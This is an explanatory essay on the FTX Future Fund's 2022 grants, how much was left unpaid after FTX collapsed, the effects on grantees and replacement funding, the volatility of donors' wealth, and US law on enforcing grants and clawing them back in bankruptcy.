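The fund treated 2022 as a test of ways to give money away quickly. By its June update, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, by three routes:

| Route | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |

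The open call gave people three weeks to apply. More than 1,700 did, and the fund accepted 4% of the applications. Initial reviewers scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored six or more, and the fund accepted only 18% of those. It had hoped to attract technology founders who were new to the field, but most of the applications it liked came from people already working in it or involved in effective altruism. The staff found the process slow and had no plans to repeat it soon.

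They were much happier with regranting. The fund set aside over $100 million for more than 100 regrantors, who each received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors could only recommend grants. Staff checked each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor had read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended him for a grant to work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose biosecurity over a pending offer from a law firm. By mid-June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

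Although these experiments drew attention, 55% of the money went to grantees the staff had picked. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, pointed out that some of the largest awards went to organisations with close ties to the staff. The Centre for Effective Altruism was awarded $13.9 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which listed MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers, was awarded $15 million. The criticism is fair, but experienced grantmakers with no ties to the main organisations would have been hard to find in so small a field.

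Effective altruism itself was the largest category, with $34 million. Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe came next with $30 million, followed by AI with $20 million. AI had the most awards, 76, but most were small. The rest of the money went to causes such as economic growth, better institutions for finding out the truth, and support for exceptionally talented people.

Forty-one awards of $500,000 or more accounted for 83% of the money, while 119 awards of less than $50,000 totaled only about $2 million. A collapse could therefore disrupt the plans of many people whose awards made up a fairly small part of the total.

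### How much the fund had paid by November

The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Kahn, but it doesn't seem to have published a list of payments. The best evidence of what it paid comes from an anonymous person familiar with the fund, who told Bloomberg News that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid. Subtracting that from the September total suggests the fund paid about $70 million, or closer to $62 million if the $90 million excludes the two offers that Our World in Data and MITRE declined.

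The fund presumably kept making awards after 1 September, so both figures may be too low. Its total awards had risen by $28 million over the summer. At that pace, they would have reached about $190 million by the time the staff resigned, which would put payments at about $100 million.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced for 2022 | At least $100 million, possibly $1 billion |
| Awarded by June | $132 million |
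| Awarded by 1 September | $160 million |
| Covered by signed agreements | No published figure |
| Paid by 10 November | Roughly $60 million to $100 million |

This estimate is shaky because one unnamed source supplied the crucial number and may have counted grants that the fund had discussed but not formally awarded. Still, it suggests that roughly half of the money awarded was never paid. PYMNTS's *Bankman-Fried’s Grand Charitable Announcements Don’t Turn Into Grants* repeats a separate figure of $190 million from other reports, but that figure covers donations to a variety of causes, so it can't show how much of the Future Fund's awarded money was paid.

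### Where the money came from

The FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent, announced in 2021 that it would receive 1% of the exchange's fee revenue, in a pledge quoted by PYMNTS. FTX's total revenue that year was about $1 billion, so 1% of its fees was at most about $10 million. That could not have paid for the Future Fund, whose awards by June 2022 would have required more than $13 billion in fees.

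The fund's launch announcement named Bankman-Fried as the main donor and mentioned major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Ellison helped run Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had co-founded and mostly owned. Wang and Singh were senior engineers at FTX. A grantee who read the announcement would have assumed that the money was the donors' own.

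The FTX estate, meaning the assets and legal claims of the bankrupt companies, gave a different account. In a July 2023 lawsuit against the four of them, it alleged that the foundation had received money directly from bank accounts containing customers' deposits (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island*). FTX Trading's *Complaint* (2023) against Bankman-Fried's parents, filed that September, calls the exchange a "piggy bank" for insiders, who allegedly used it to fund Alameda's trading, property purchases and charitable gifts. It quotes a 2022 message from his father, Joseph Bankman, about donations he would decide on: "We'd fund them from FTX or Alameda."

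These arguments come from a party trying to recover money, and Bankman's message doesn't mention the Future Fund. But at least one of the fund's payments fits the allegation. The pandemic-preparedness group 1Day Sooner told Bloomberg News that its $25,000 grant in May 2022 had come by wire from North Dimension. North Dimension was an Alameda company whose bank account received dollars that customers were sending to FTX.

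It may never be clear how much of the fund's money came from customers. John Ray, who ran the FTX companies in bankruptcy, called it "extremely challenging" to tell their operating funds from customers' deposits, as quoted in Finance Magnates' *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered*. Once an account holds both kinds of money, nobody can say whether the $25,000 that went to 1Day Sooner came from customers. The source also matters somewhat less if a company already owes its customers more than it has, because every gift it makes then leaves less for them.

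### How FTX failed

FTX's customers thought the exchange was keeping their money for them, but Alameda had been taking it for its own use. In a complaint, the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2022), put the missing deposits at over $8 billion.

Alameda's balance sheet looked healthy only because it included a huge holding of FTT, a token that FTX had created. As with Shiba Inu, nobody could have sold that much of it at close to the quoted price. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported how much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT. Binance, a rival exchange, then said it would sell its own FTT. The price collapsed, and FTX customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars at once.

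FTX could not pay them. It had lent more than half of its $16 billion in deposits to its sister company, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Scientist's *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*. It stopped withdrawals, and a provisional deal to sell the business to Binance fell through within about a day. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

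The Future Fund's team, which by then also included Avital Balwit, resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), though some other reports say the 11th. In an open letter, they wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the money, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Their departure left grantees with nobody to ask about late payments, but they could probably have done little by staying. Any money they sent that week would have been an obvious target for the estate to claw back.

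### What happened to grantees

Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 to cover tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reported that his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

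He was one of at least 20 researchers at leading universities who were each awarded more than $100,000. University projects accounted for more than $13 million of the awards Howcroft could count. Academics may have been especially likely to still be waiting for payment when FTX failed, because universities need to know who is paying them. On the EA Forum, a research administrator at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the university had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's charitable status. Staff at other campuses asked for details as basic as an address.

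The best-documented case of a grant paid only in part came from a different charity, Building a Stronger Future, which Bankman-Fried had set up with his brother Gabe. It awarded $5 million to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, for reporting on pandemics. ProPublica received the first third in February 2022. The other instalments were due in April 2023 and April 2024, but the charity put them on hold after FTX collapsed. ProPublica's leaders told staff that they would continue the work with other money.

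It is harder to name grantees that the Future Fund itself paid only in part. Bloomberg tried to contact all of the roughly 200 recipients listed on the fund's website, and many declined to talk or did not reply. Those who had been paid had reasons to keep quiet. 1Day Sooner had received a further $350,000 in August, the full amount it had been promised, and was not spending the money because it did not know whether it could keep it.

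### Replacement money

Open Philanthropy made the main offer of help, inviting applications from affected grantees who worked on biosecurity or AI risk, or on building the longtermist part of effective altruism. Grantees could apply if they had never received some or all of their money, or if they had received it and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The form was short, and one applicant reported that Open Philanthropy asked for the old Future Fund proposal and told people not to write anything new. It aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner for urgent cases.

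Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace any of the Future Fund's grants. It judged each project by its usual standard, which it was raising because the field now had less money, and it warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants. Its offer covered three subjects, which correspond to about $84 million of the $132 million that the Future Fund had awarded by June. More than a third of the money had therefore gone to work outside the offer. Open Philanthropy also declined to insure grantees against having to repay money they had already received. One commenter thought such insurance might backfire, since an estate is more likely to sue somebody who can pay.

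Nonlinear, a non-profit working on AI safety, also offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 to grantees in immediate trouble. Forum users shared lists of other funders with open calls, which included FLI's doctoral fellowship in AI safety. The fellowship covers five years of tuition and living costs and had a deadline of 15 November. Money from another cryptocurrency fortune, Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens, had paid for that programme.

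The only clear figure for replacement funding is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy recommended for individuals who needed support with a change of career plans. That is less than 1% of the missing $90 million, but it excludes replacement grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately among its other grants. Someone asked on the forum five months later how much the programme had paid out, but nobody gave a total.

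The $753,162 looks more substantial next to the Future Fund's smaller awards. By June the fund had made 119 awards under $50,000, totaling about $2 million, and it had surely paid some of them already. Funders could have replaced nearly all the small unpaid grants for a few million dollars. Replacing the large ones would have cost far more, and a new funder might reasonably have decided that some of them were bad ideas.

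### Whether an unpaid grantee could enforce the promise

American courts generally do not enforce a promise to make a gift unless the recipient gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Judges have sometimes looked hard for consideration when the promise was to a charity. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), a woman had pledged $5,000 to a college, paid $1,000 early and then changed her mind. New York's highest court made her estate pay the rest, reasoning that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to name a scholarship fund after her.

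A promise can also be binding because someone relied on it, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the usual statement of the rule. The person making the promise must have had reason to expect that someone would act on it, someone must have done so, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. Even then, a court may award only what the person lost by relying on the promise, which can be much less than the sum promised.

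The *Restatement* drops the need to prove reliance for pledges to charities, but states differ on whether to follow it. Iowa's supreme court has followed it, but the highest court in Massachusetts declined to in 1989, when a synagogue tried to collect $25,000 that a dying man had promised orally. The synagogue had included the money in its budget, but the court did not think that was enough to show reliance.

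Nobody could have sued over the plan to give away $100 million, because the FTX Future Fund had not promised that money to anyone in particular. A regrantor's recommendation gave little more basis for a claim, since regrantors could not speak for the fund, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund’s regranting program*. An award letter gave a stronger basis if the grantee had acted on it, as Kettnaker had by enrolling and incurring a term's fees. Someone in Leach's position who had turned down a law firm and then never received the grant would also have had a serious argument. A charity that had only included an award in next year's budget would have had a weak one, at least in Massachusetts.

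A signed grant agreement would usually help most, because the grantee promises particular work in return. But grant agreements often let the funder stop paying, and courts sometimes treat a grant as a conditional gift even when both sides have signed.

A grantee also had to work out whom to sue. The awards came in the foundation's name, but at least some of the payments came from Alameda's companies. FTX's representatives declined to tell Howcroft whether the foundation was part of the bankruptcy. If the foundation alone had made the promise, a grantee might have had a good claim against a charity with hardly any money, but no claim against the exchange.

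If the grantee did have a claim against one of the bankrupt companies, the unpaid grant would rank with general unsecured debts, such as suppliers' unpaid bills. Creditors with collateral are paid first, up to the value of that collateral. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy and certain debts to which Congress gives priority, such as some unpaid wages and taxes. General unsecured creditors share what remains, and shareholders get anything left after that.

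In most bankruptcies, a grantee with a claim would get a few cents on the dollar, but FTX's estate recovered an unusually large amount. Under the plan the court confirmed in October 2024, creditors other than governments were expected to recover the full value of their accepted claims, measured in dollars at the time of the filing. A grantee with an accepted claim for $158,000 might therefore have collected all of it, but years too late to pay for a doctorate.

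Getting the claim accepted would have been difficult, because the estate could argue that an insolvent company had promised money and got nothing of equal value in return. Bankruptcy law lets an estate cancel such a promise on much the same grounds as it recovers a completed gift, and FTX Trading asked the court to do both in its complaint against Bankman-Fried's parents. Grantees who had received part of their money faced another problem, because a court must reject a claim from anyone holding a payment that the estate is entitled to recover, unless they return it first. If they claimed the rest of a grant, they would have risked the estate demanding back money they had already spent.

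No court appears to have ruled on an unpaid Future Fund award. The nearest known dispute concerns Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former trader Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's charitable giving. He wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to Manifold for Charity, the non-profit behind Manifund. The FTX Recovery Trust, which has managed the estate since January 2025, opposed this, and he accused it of a "vendetta", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). A bonus is pay for work, so an employee has a better argument for receiving it than most grantees would have had for their awards. Most grantees were still waiting for the money to start their work.

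## Planning long projects on unstable wealth

A research group can run short of money when its donor's fortune shrinks, even if the donor pays every grant on time. In 2022, Meta's shares and the main cryptocurrencies each lost about two thirds of their value. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder remaining after FTX failed, paused most new longtermist grants for several weeks and then became more selective. By late 2026 the field had the opposite problem, because it expected more than three times as much money as the year before.

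### How a fall in price reaches a research group

A doctorate takes three to five years, and an experienced researcher who moves to a new city for a job usually wants at least two years of guaranteed pay. A research group's own grant may cover only one year, with renewal expected but not promised. The group has to pay the same salaries every month, even though the donor's fortune changes in value daily.

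When the price of a donor's assets falls, the money in a group's bank account is safe, and any cut comes when its grant is up for renewal. The group's runway is how long it can keep working on the money it already holds. A group with eighteen months of runway and three-year contracts has promised salaries for twice as long as it can pay them. Shorter contracts would only move the risk to the researchers. One grantmaker who considered replacing twelve-month grants with three-month ones expected many recipients to spend much of the three months looking for jobs.

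Suppose a donor has $1 billion, 90% of it in one asset and the rest in cash, and gives away $50 million a year. If the asset falls by 65%, the holding drops from $900 million to $315 million, and the donor's total wealth, including the cash, drops to $415 million. Giving $50 million a year now takes 12% of the donor's wealth, up from 5%.

If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a donor can give away 5% a year forever. At 12%, the money runs out in about eleven years. Returning to 5% would mean cutting grants to about $21 million a year. A donor willing to spend everything within twenty years can give about 8%, or $33 million a year, which cuts grants by a third instead of nearly three fifths. A recovery may come too late to help, because the asset must rise by 186% to regain its old price, and the donor won't benefit from that rise on any shares sold at the bottom to pay for grants.

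Jaan Tallinn explicitly tied his five-year funding pledge to the price of ether. The formula set his minimum for 2024 at $42 million, but would give only $18 million at ether's 2022 low of roughly $900.

### How much these fortunes swing

Volatility is the size of an asset's typical price swings, usually given as the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Analysts normally estimate it by multiplying the standard deviation of daily price changes by the square root of the number of trading days in a year. For an asset that trades every day, a volatility of 43% corresponds to a typical daily move of a little over 2%. The 10% daily swings assumed earlier for a meme coin correspond to a yearly volatility of about 190%.

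| Asset | Approximate yearly volatility |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 43% in the year to October 2026; 64% on average over ten years |
| Ether | 60% to 75% in recent years |
| Meta shares | 35% to 40% in an ordinary year, over 60% in 2022 |
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | 15% to 20% |

The bitcoin figures come from Grayscale, a company that sells cryptocurrency funds, as reported by Faridi (2026) in *Bitcoin (BTC) Volatility Drops Into S&P 500 Territory As Asset Matures*. Five years earlier, bitcoin's one-year volatility was 81%. Grayscale has an interest in making bitcoin look stable, but Coin Metrics' *CMBI Single Asset Series Factsheet* (2024) fits the same decline, with a figure of 50% for November 2024. Other tokens are more volatile. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Accounts for 30% to 46% of Crypto Sector Return Variation* (2026) gives a range of 49% to 85% for six groups of them. *Bitcoin's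 Role in a Traditional Portfolio* (2026), a cryptocurrency manager's study, gives a volatility of only 8.5% for an ordinary mixture of 60% shares and 40% bonds.

Despite lower volatility, bitcoin's price fell 43.7% in the year to August 2026, according to MarketVector (2026), and its low in that period, $59,670, was 53% below its high. A fall of 43.7% in a year is bad but not extraordinary for an asset with a volatility of 43%.

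A textbook model gives a rough estimate of how often the 65% fall in the example should happen. If the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve with no trend, an asset with 70% volatility loses that much in about one year out of fifteen, and an asset with 40% volatility does so about once in two centuries. Meta's shares fell almost that far in 2022, only ten years after the company went public, so the model probably greatly understates the risk for single shares.

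### Why two donors may be little safer than one

A charity with two donors seems safer than a charity with one, but how much safer depends on correlation. This is a measure of how closely two prices move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (always together). If two donors have equal holdings, each with volatility *σ*, and the correlation between the holdings is *ρ*, the volatility of their combined wealth is

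*σ* × √((1 + *ρ*) / 2).

With 70% volatility and no correlation, this comes to about 49%. With a correlation of 0.8 it is about 66%, so the second donor has removed hardly any of the risk. For *n* equal donors the formula becomes *σ* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*), which gives these results:

| Number of donors | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
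| 2 | 49% | 56% | 66% |
| 5 | 31% | 46% | 64% |
| 10 | 22% | 43% | 63% |

Ten donors whose assets have a correlation of 0.8 are riskier together than two whose assets have a correlation of 0.3. Adding donors reduces risk even less when their wealth is unequal. If one of two donors holds 80% of the money, their combined volatility is about 58% even when their assets move independently. In AI safety, one funder supplies around 70% of the funding.

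The right correlation to use is uncertain. Polizu, de la Mata and colleagues, at the financial data firm S&P Global, found a correlation of about 0.3 since 2020 between bitcoin and the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies. *Bitcoin's Correlation With the S&P 500 Just Hit 0.80* (Daodu, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.80 with that broader index on 6 November 2026. Daodu added that bitcoin had been falling with shares but missing their rebounds, which is the worst combination for a charity that depends on both. He also warned that earlier periods of tight correlation had ended in opposite ways, so the high figure may not last.

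An average over several years can hide what happens in the bad months, which matter most to a grantee. An index can also be a poor stand-in for a donor who owns one company. In February 2025, when investors were selling risky assets, bitcoin fell 17% and the Nasdaq-100 only 2%, but Polizu and colleagues noted that Tesla fell by more than 23%. Elon Musk's fortune depends on Tesla shares, though this example covers only one month and one company.

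### Shares and tokens fell together in 2022

Central banks raised interest rates quickly in 2022, and investors sold the assets whose prices depended most on optimism. Meta also had its own problems, including falling advertising income and heavy spending on virtual reality. Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's other listed company, lost about four fifths of its market value. The table includes a cryptocurrency index published by MSCI (2025).

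| Asset | Change in 2022 | $100 from the start of 2022, by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta shares | −64% | $105 |
| Bitcoin | −64% | $91 |
| Ether | −67% | $62 |
| MSCI's cryptocurrency index | −69% | $72 |
| S&P 500, without dividends | −19% | $100 |

Someone who had split their wealth between Meta and bitcoin would have lost nearly as much as someone who held either alone. FTX's failure also removed one donor completely and helped push down the price of the tokens that other donors still held.

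In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, though it kept paying for what it had already promised and made some urgent grants. Staff said they paused partly because far more projects would compete for their money now that FTX's was gone. Their available capital had also fallen with the markets, particularly with Meta, and they expected the longtermist community and their own spending to keep growing. They added that published estimates of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's wealth were misleadingly low, partly because they left out money already in foundations, and that Meta made up less of the couple's portfolio than some people assumed.

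Holden Karnofsky, who led the longtermist side, announced the end of the pause early the next year in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023). He explained that staff had ranked nearly all the grants of the previous eighteen months, along with some by FTX-linked funders, by how much good they expected per dollar. They then estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last twenty to fifty years, and looked at how far down the ranking that budget would reach.

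About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending in those eighteen months would have met the new standard outright. Another 30% would have met it only under certain conditions, for example if the grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have passed. He called the exercise "very messy" and stressed that the other 45% was not necessarily bad.

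Despite the higher bar, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. New competition may therefore have been a bigger problem for a typical grantee than Meta's share price, though Karnofsky did not say how much each had contributed.

Some readers thought Open Philanthropy should have spent considerably more that year. They argued that FTX's collapse had removed money from the field but not researchers or ideas, so the best unfunded project was suddenly much better than usual. Others replied that many of FTX's grantees might never find another funder. In that case, supporting them for a year or two would only delay the end of their projects, and it would be kinder and cheaper to give them about three months' money to find other work.

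The disagreement depends mostly on whether the shortage was temporary. If Open Philanthropy could have known that Meta's share price would nearly triple in 2023, it should have been more generous in 2022. But a share that has lost 64% of its value can easily lose half of what remains, so the staff had good reason to be careful. The argument about unusually good projects is stronger because it would hold even if the price never recovered.

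### From shortage to rapid growth

Open Philanthropy gave away more than $750 million in 2023, nearly double what it gave in 2021. That total includes global health and farm animal welfare, so it doesn't show that funding for catastrophic-risk work grew as quickly. Smaller funders seem to have lacked money for longer. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals, was still telling donors that it was unusually short of money.

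By 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to more than double its 2025 grants for AI and other catastrophic risks. The funders in Manifund's bulletin together expected to more than triple theirs, although some of that funding was only planned.

Bitcoin was falling during much of this growth. The two kinds of fortune can therefore move in opposite directions for a year or more, and when they do, a field with both kinds of donor is better off. In 2026 Moskovitz agreed to pay for nearly half of the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn usually gives. This may have had nothing to do with cryptocurrency prices, but one donor can help in this way when another's assets are down. Such help would be less likely in a year like 2022.

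### The costs of growing quickly

Suppose a group of ten people triples in size within a year. The original ten, who know the work, also have to interview, train and manage twenty newcomers. If funding then falls by half, the group has to dismiss fifteen people. It is still larger than when it started, but it may have signed an office lease for thirty, and some of the people it dismisses will have left secure jobs to join.

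Money can also grow faster than the number of people able to judge how to spend it. In early 2022, when funders expected FTX's money to keep coming, Open Philanthropy's team for building the longtermist community said it was spending less time evaluating opportunities and more time creating them, because it had concluded that most of what it wanted to fund would be good enough anyway. At the time, the FTX Future Fund was approving most of its regrantors' recommendations within 72 hours. Less than a year later, Open Philanthropy ranked about 30% of its recent longtermist spending below even the conditional standard. This shows how many projects were worth funding only while money was plentiful. It doesn't prove that the grantmaking was careless, because Open Philanthropy's standard had gone up.

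The same pressure exists in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser expected each new grantmaker at Coefficient to move $30 million or more in the first year. At $500,000 per grant, that is at least sixty grants, more than one a week. A busy grantmaker can instead make fewer, larger grants to well-known organisations, but the field then learns less about new people, and those organisations have to absorb the growth.

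Slow growth also has drawbacks. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022), a nuclear policy expert who had worked for many years in philanthropy, described funders who keep a group on "philanthropic life-support" for years, paying just enough for it to survive and too little for it to do its job well. She thought groups needed large, flexible grants over several years to take risks and attract talent, but she listed as an open question how well existing nuclear organisations could absorb a large influx of money. Anyone who expects the most dangerous period of AI development to come within a few years has reason to accept some waste to move sooner.

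The danger also depends on what the money buys. Computing time, prizes and one-off surveys need no further funding the following year. A new department does need continued funding, as does a doctoral programme, because students admitted this year will still need stipends four years from now. A donor with a windfall can therefore do a lot of good through one-off spending, and can pay for long commitments in full at the start.

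### Older foundations and governments also leave

A fair comparison between technology donors and other funders has to allow for the others changing course too. The MacArthur Foundation, which lives on a large endowment, had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. Between 2014 and 2020 it gave about $15 million a year, roughly a third of the $47 million that Toma counted from all private donors. At the end of 2020 it decided to end this support, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*.

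Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, blamed MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear funding on changing fashions among grantmakers. Falling markets were not the cause, he pointed out, because the foundation's assets had been growing along with the stock market. Consultants hired by MacArthur to assess its nuclear programme, which aimed to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, could see no clear way for its grants to achieve its goals in the time available. Krepon thought this a poor test, because success in his field often means that nothing happened. He was not a neutral judge, since he co-founded the Stimson Center, a think tank that MacArthur had supported, but several other grantees made the same point.

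MacArthur told grantees by email in February 2021. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said nobody he knew in the field had expected it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets*. The foundation then spent about $30 million more over three years to help the field adjust, twice its usual yearly giving.

This made the loss of funding easier to absorb but did not replace the money. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) looked at ten organisations that it considered essential to the field. Nearly half had found at least some replacement funding by the end, but most were worried about whether they could carry on as before. The evaluation has only limited evidence of the massive loss of experts that Toma had predicted. A few grantees had noticed that women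 and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. The evaluation relies mainly on interviews, and some interviewees might have hoped to receive MacArthur funding again.

In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a group of funders that would give $10.2 million in new money over two years, a yearly rate about a third of what MacArthur's had been. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, saw this as a chance to reverse a long decline. The number of foundations making grants in international security had fallen from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, long before MacArthur left. The Hewlett Foundation had also left the field, after starting a nuclear programme in 2008 and making its last grants in 2014. According to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), Hewlett always meant the programme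 to be temporary but did not say at the start when it would end.

Governments can withdraw funding more abruptly. In 2025 US agencies cancelled thousands of active research grants, though courts later restored some of them. According to Granted AI, a site for grant seekers, the administration also proposed cutting the main science agencies by about $30.5 billion, compared with $16.7 billion of private funding for science in 2022. Congress sets the budget, so the proposal may not take effect, but on these figures private donors could not make up for a cut of that size.

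As the objection says, a conventional endowment or a government budget guarantees nothing. But MacArthur still had its money, so it could choose when to leave and gave three years' notice. Open Philanthropy had some of the same freedom in 2022 and honoured its existing commitments. The Future Fund had none, and roughly half of what it had awarded was never paid. MacArthur also supplied only a third of its field's private money. If Coefficient left AI safety, the field would lose about twice that share.

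### What is special to cryptocurrency

High volatility is not unique to cryptocurrency. Over the past year, the shares of about one in five S&P 500 companies swung more than bitcoin, and Meta's shares fell as far as bitcoin in 2022. A founder whose wealth is nearly all in one company can have much the same problem as one who holds mostly a single token, and either may lose interest in a cause while still rich.

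Smaller tokens have larger price swings than bitcoin and trade in thin markets, which made Shiba Inu so hard to sell. Even bitcoin can crash suddenly, because many traders buy it with borrowed money and exchanges automatically close their positions when the price drops, which pushes it down further. On Friday 10 October 2025, after news about tariffs, bitcoin fell 8% in twenty minutes. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged cryptocurrency positions over the next day or two. US stock markets had already shut for the weekend, but cryptocurrency trading continued. A twenty-minute drop matters little to a research group with a three-year budget, unless its donor had also borrowed against the tokens and had to sell.

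Meta had billions of dollars in profits in 2022, which gave investors a reason to buy its shares again. Bitcoin has no profits, so its recovery depended entirely on what buyers would pay. It still recovered most of its losses by the end of 2023, but ether and the broader index lagged far behind.

The risk most specific to cryptocurrency is the failure of an exchange. Customers who leave tokens on an exchange own a claim on the company, as Polizu and colleagues explain, and the company may not hold enough to pay them. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune consisted largely of his stake in one exchange, FTX, and its tokens, so it almost vanished within days. A fall in Meta's share price could only reduce future grants, whereas FTX's bankruptcy also threatened money that charities had already received and, in many cases, spent.

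## How a bankrupt donor's gifts can be clawed back

A charity in the United States may have to return a donation years later if the company that gave it goes bankrupt. This can happen even if the charity knew of no wrongdoing and has already spent the money. By May 2024 the FTX estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. It has sued others, and in February 2026 a Delaware judge allowed most of its case against one, Goodly Labs, to go ahead.

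A clawback is the recovery of money that a bankrupt donor gave away or paid out before filing for bankruptcy. Suppose a company owes ten suppliers $100,000 each and has only $300,000 left. If they share it equally, each gets 30 cents on the dollar. If the company gives $200,000 to a charity the week before it files, each supplier gets 10 cents, so the suppliers have in effect paid for the whole gift. If the company instead pays one supplier in full, the other nine share $200,000 and get about 22 cents on the dollar. The bankruptcy estate can recover either payment, but under different sections of the US Bankruptcy Code.

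### Debts paid shortly before bankruptcy

Section 547 lets the estate recover a preference, which is a payment that favours one creditor over the rest. The estate must show that the company was insolvent, that the payment was for a debt the company already owed, and that the creditor got more than it would have in a liquidation. The payment must also fall within the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider, such as a director. The estate does not have to show that the creditor acted dishonestly. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so its 90-day period began on 13 August.

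Creditors have several defences. They can keep payments that a company made on its usual terms in the ordinary course of business, and payments for something they supplied at the same time. When FTX filed, creditors of a business could also keep payments totalling less than $7,575. The U.S. Code currently requires an estate to make reasonable enquiries before it demands a preference back, and to consider any defences it could be expected to know about.

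Most grants don't fit the definition of a preference, because a donor giving money away is not usually paying a debt. Even so, many grantees worried most about this 90-day period in the days after FTX failed. In October 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, in a *Memorandum Order*, applied the debt requirement in a case involving Neil Patel, an online marketer whose companies had received more than $30 million from FTX. The estate wanted two of the payments back as preferences, of $14.8 million and $6 million, but the court dismissed those claims because FTX had paid in advance. A debt generally arises when the customer receives the goods or services, so FTX had owed nothing yet, even though its contracts required early payment.

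A grant paid at the start of a project looks much like those advance payments. The estate would have a better argument if the grant reimbursed a charity for work already done and the funder was legally bound to pay. Even then, the estate would have to show that the bankrupt company itself owed the money.

### Gifts as fraudulent transfers

The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* gives an estate two main ways to undo a payment the donor made before going bankrupt. The greater danger for charities is section 548, on fraudulent transfers, which covers payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing. Despite the name, the recipient need not have deceived anyone.

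An estate can prove actual fraud by showing that the company made the payment with intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. Only the payer's intent matters. People rarely write this intent down, so courts usually infer it from circumstances that lawyers call badges of fraud, such as secrecy or a transfer to a relative.

Alternatively, an estate can prove constructive fraud, which requires no bad intent. It must show that the company got less than reasonably equivalent value for the payment and that it was in financial trouble. The company meets the second condition if it was insolvent at the time, became insolvent because of the payment, was left with too little capital for its business, or expected to run up debts it could not pay. An honest company that makes a gift without realising that it is insolvent has therefore made a constructively fraudulent transfer.

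Section 544 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, *Trustee as lien creditor and as successor to certain creditors and purchasers*, also lets the estate use an unsecured creditor's rights under state law, which often reaches further back. The Delaware Code's *Extinguishment of cause of action* (2025) generally gives a creditor four years from the transfer to sue, and sometimes longer for actual fraud. If that time has not run out when the company files for bankruptcy, the estate can take over the claim. For FTX, four years goes back to November 2018, before the exchange existed, so all of its gifts fall within the period.

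| Type of claim | What the estate must show | Normal reach | Start of the period for FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (section 547) | An insolvent company paid an existing debt, and the creditor did better than in a liquidation | 90 days, or a year for insiders | 13 August 2022 |
| Actual fraud (section 548) | The company meant to hinder, delay or defraud creditors | Two years | 11 November 2020 |
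| Constructive fraud (section 548) | The company got too little in return while in financial trouble | Two years | 11 November 2020 |
| Delaware law (through section 544) | Nearly the same as for section 548 | Four years | 11 November 2018 |

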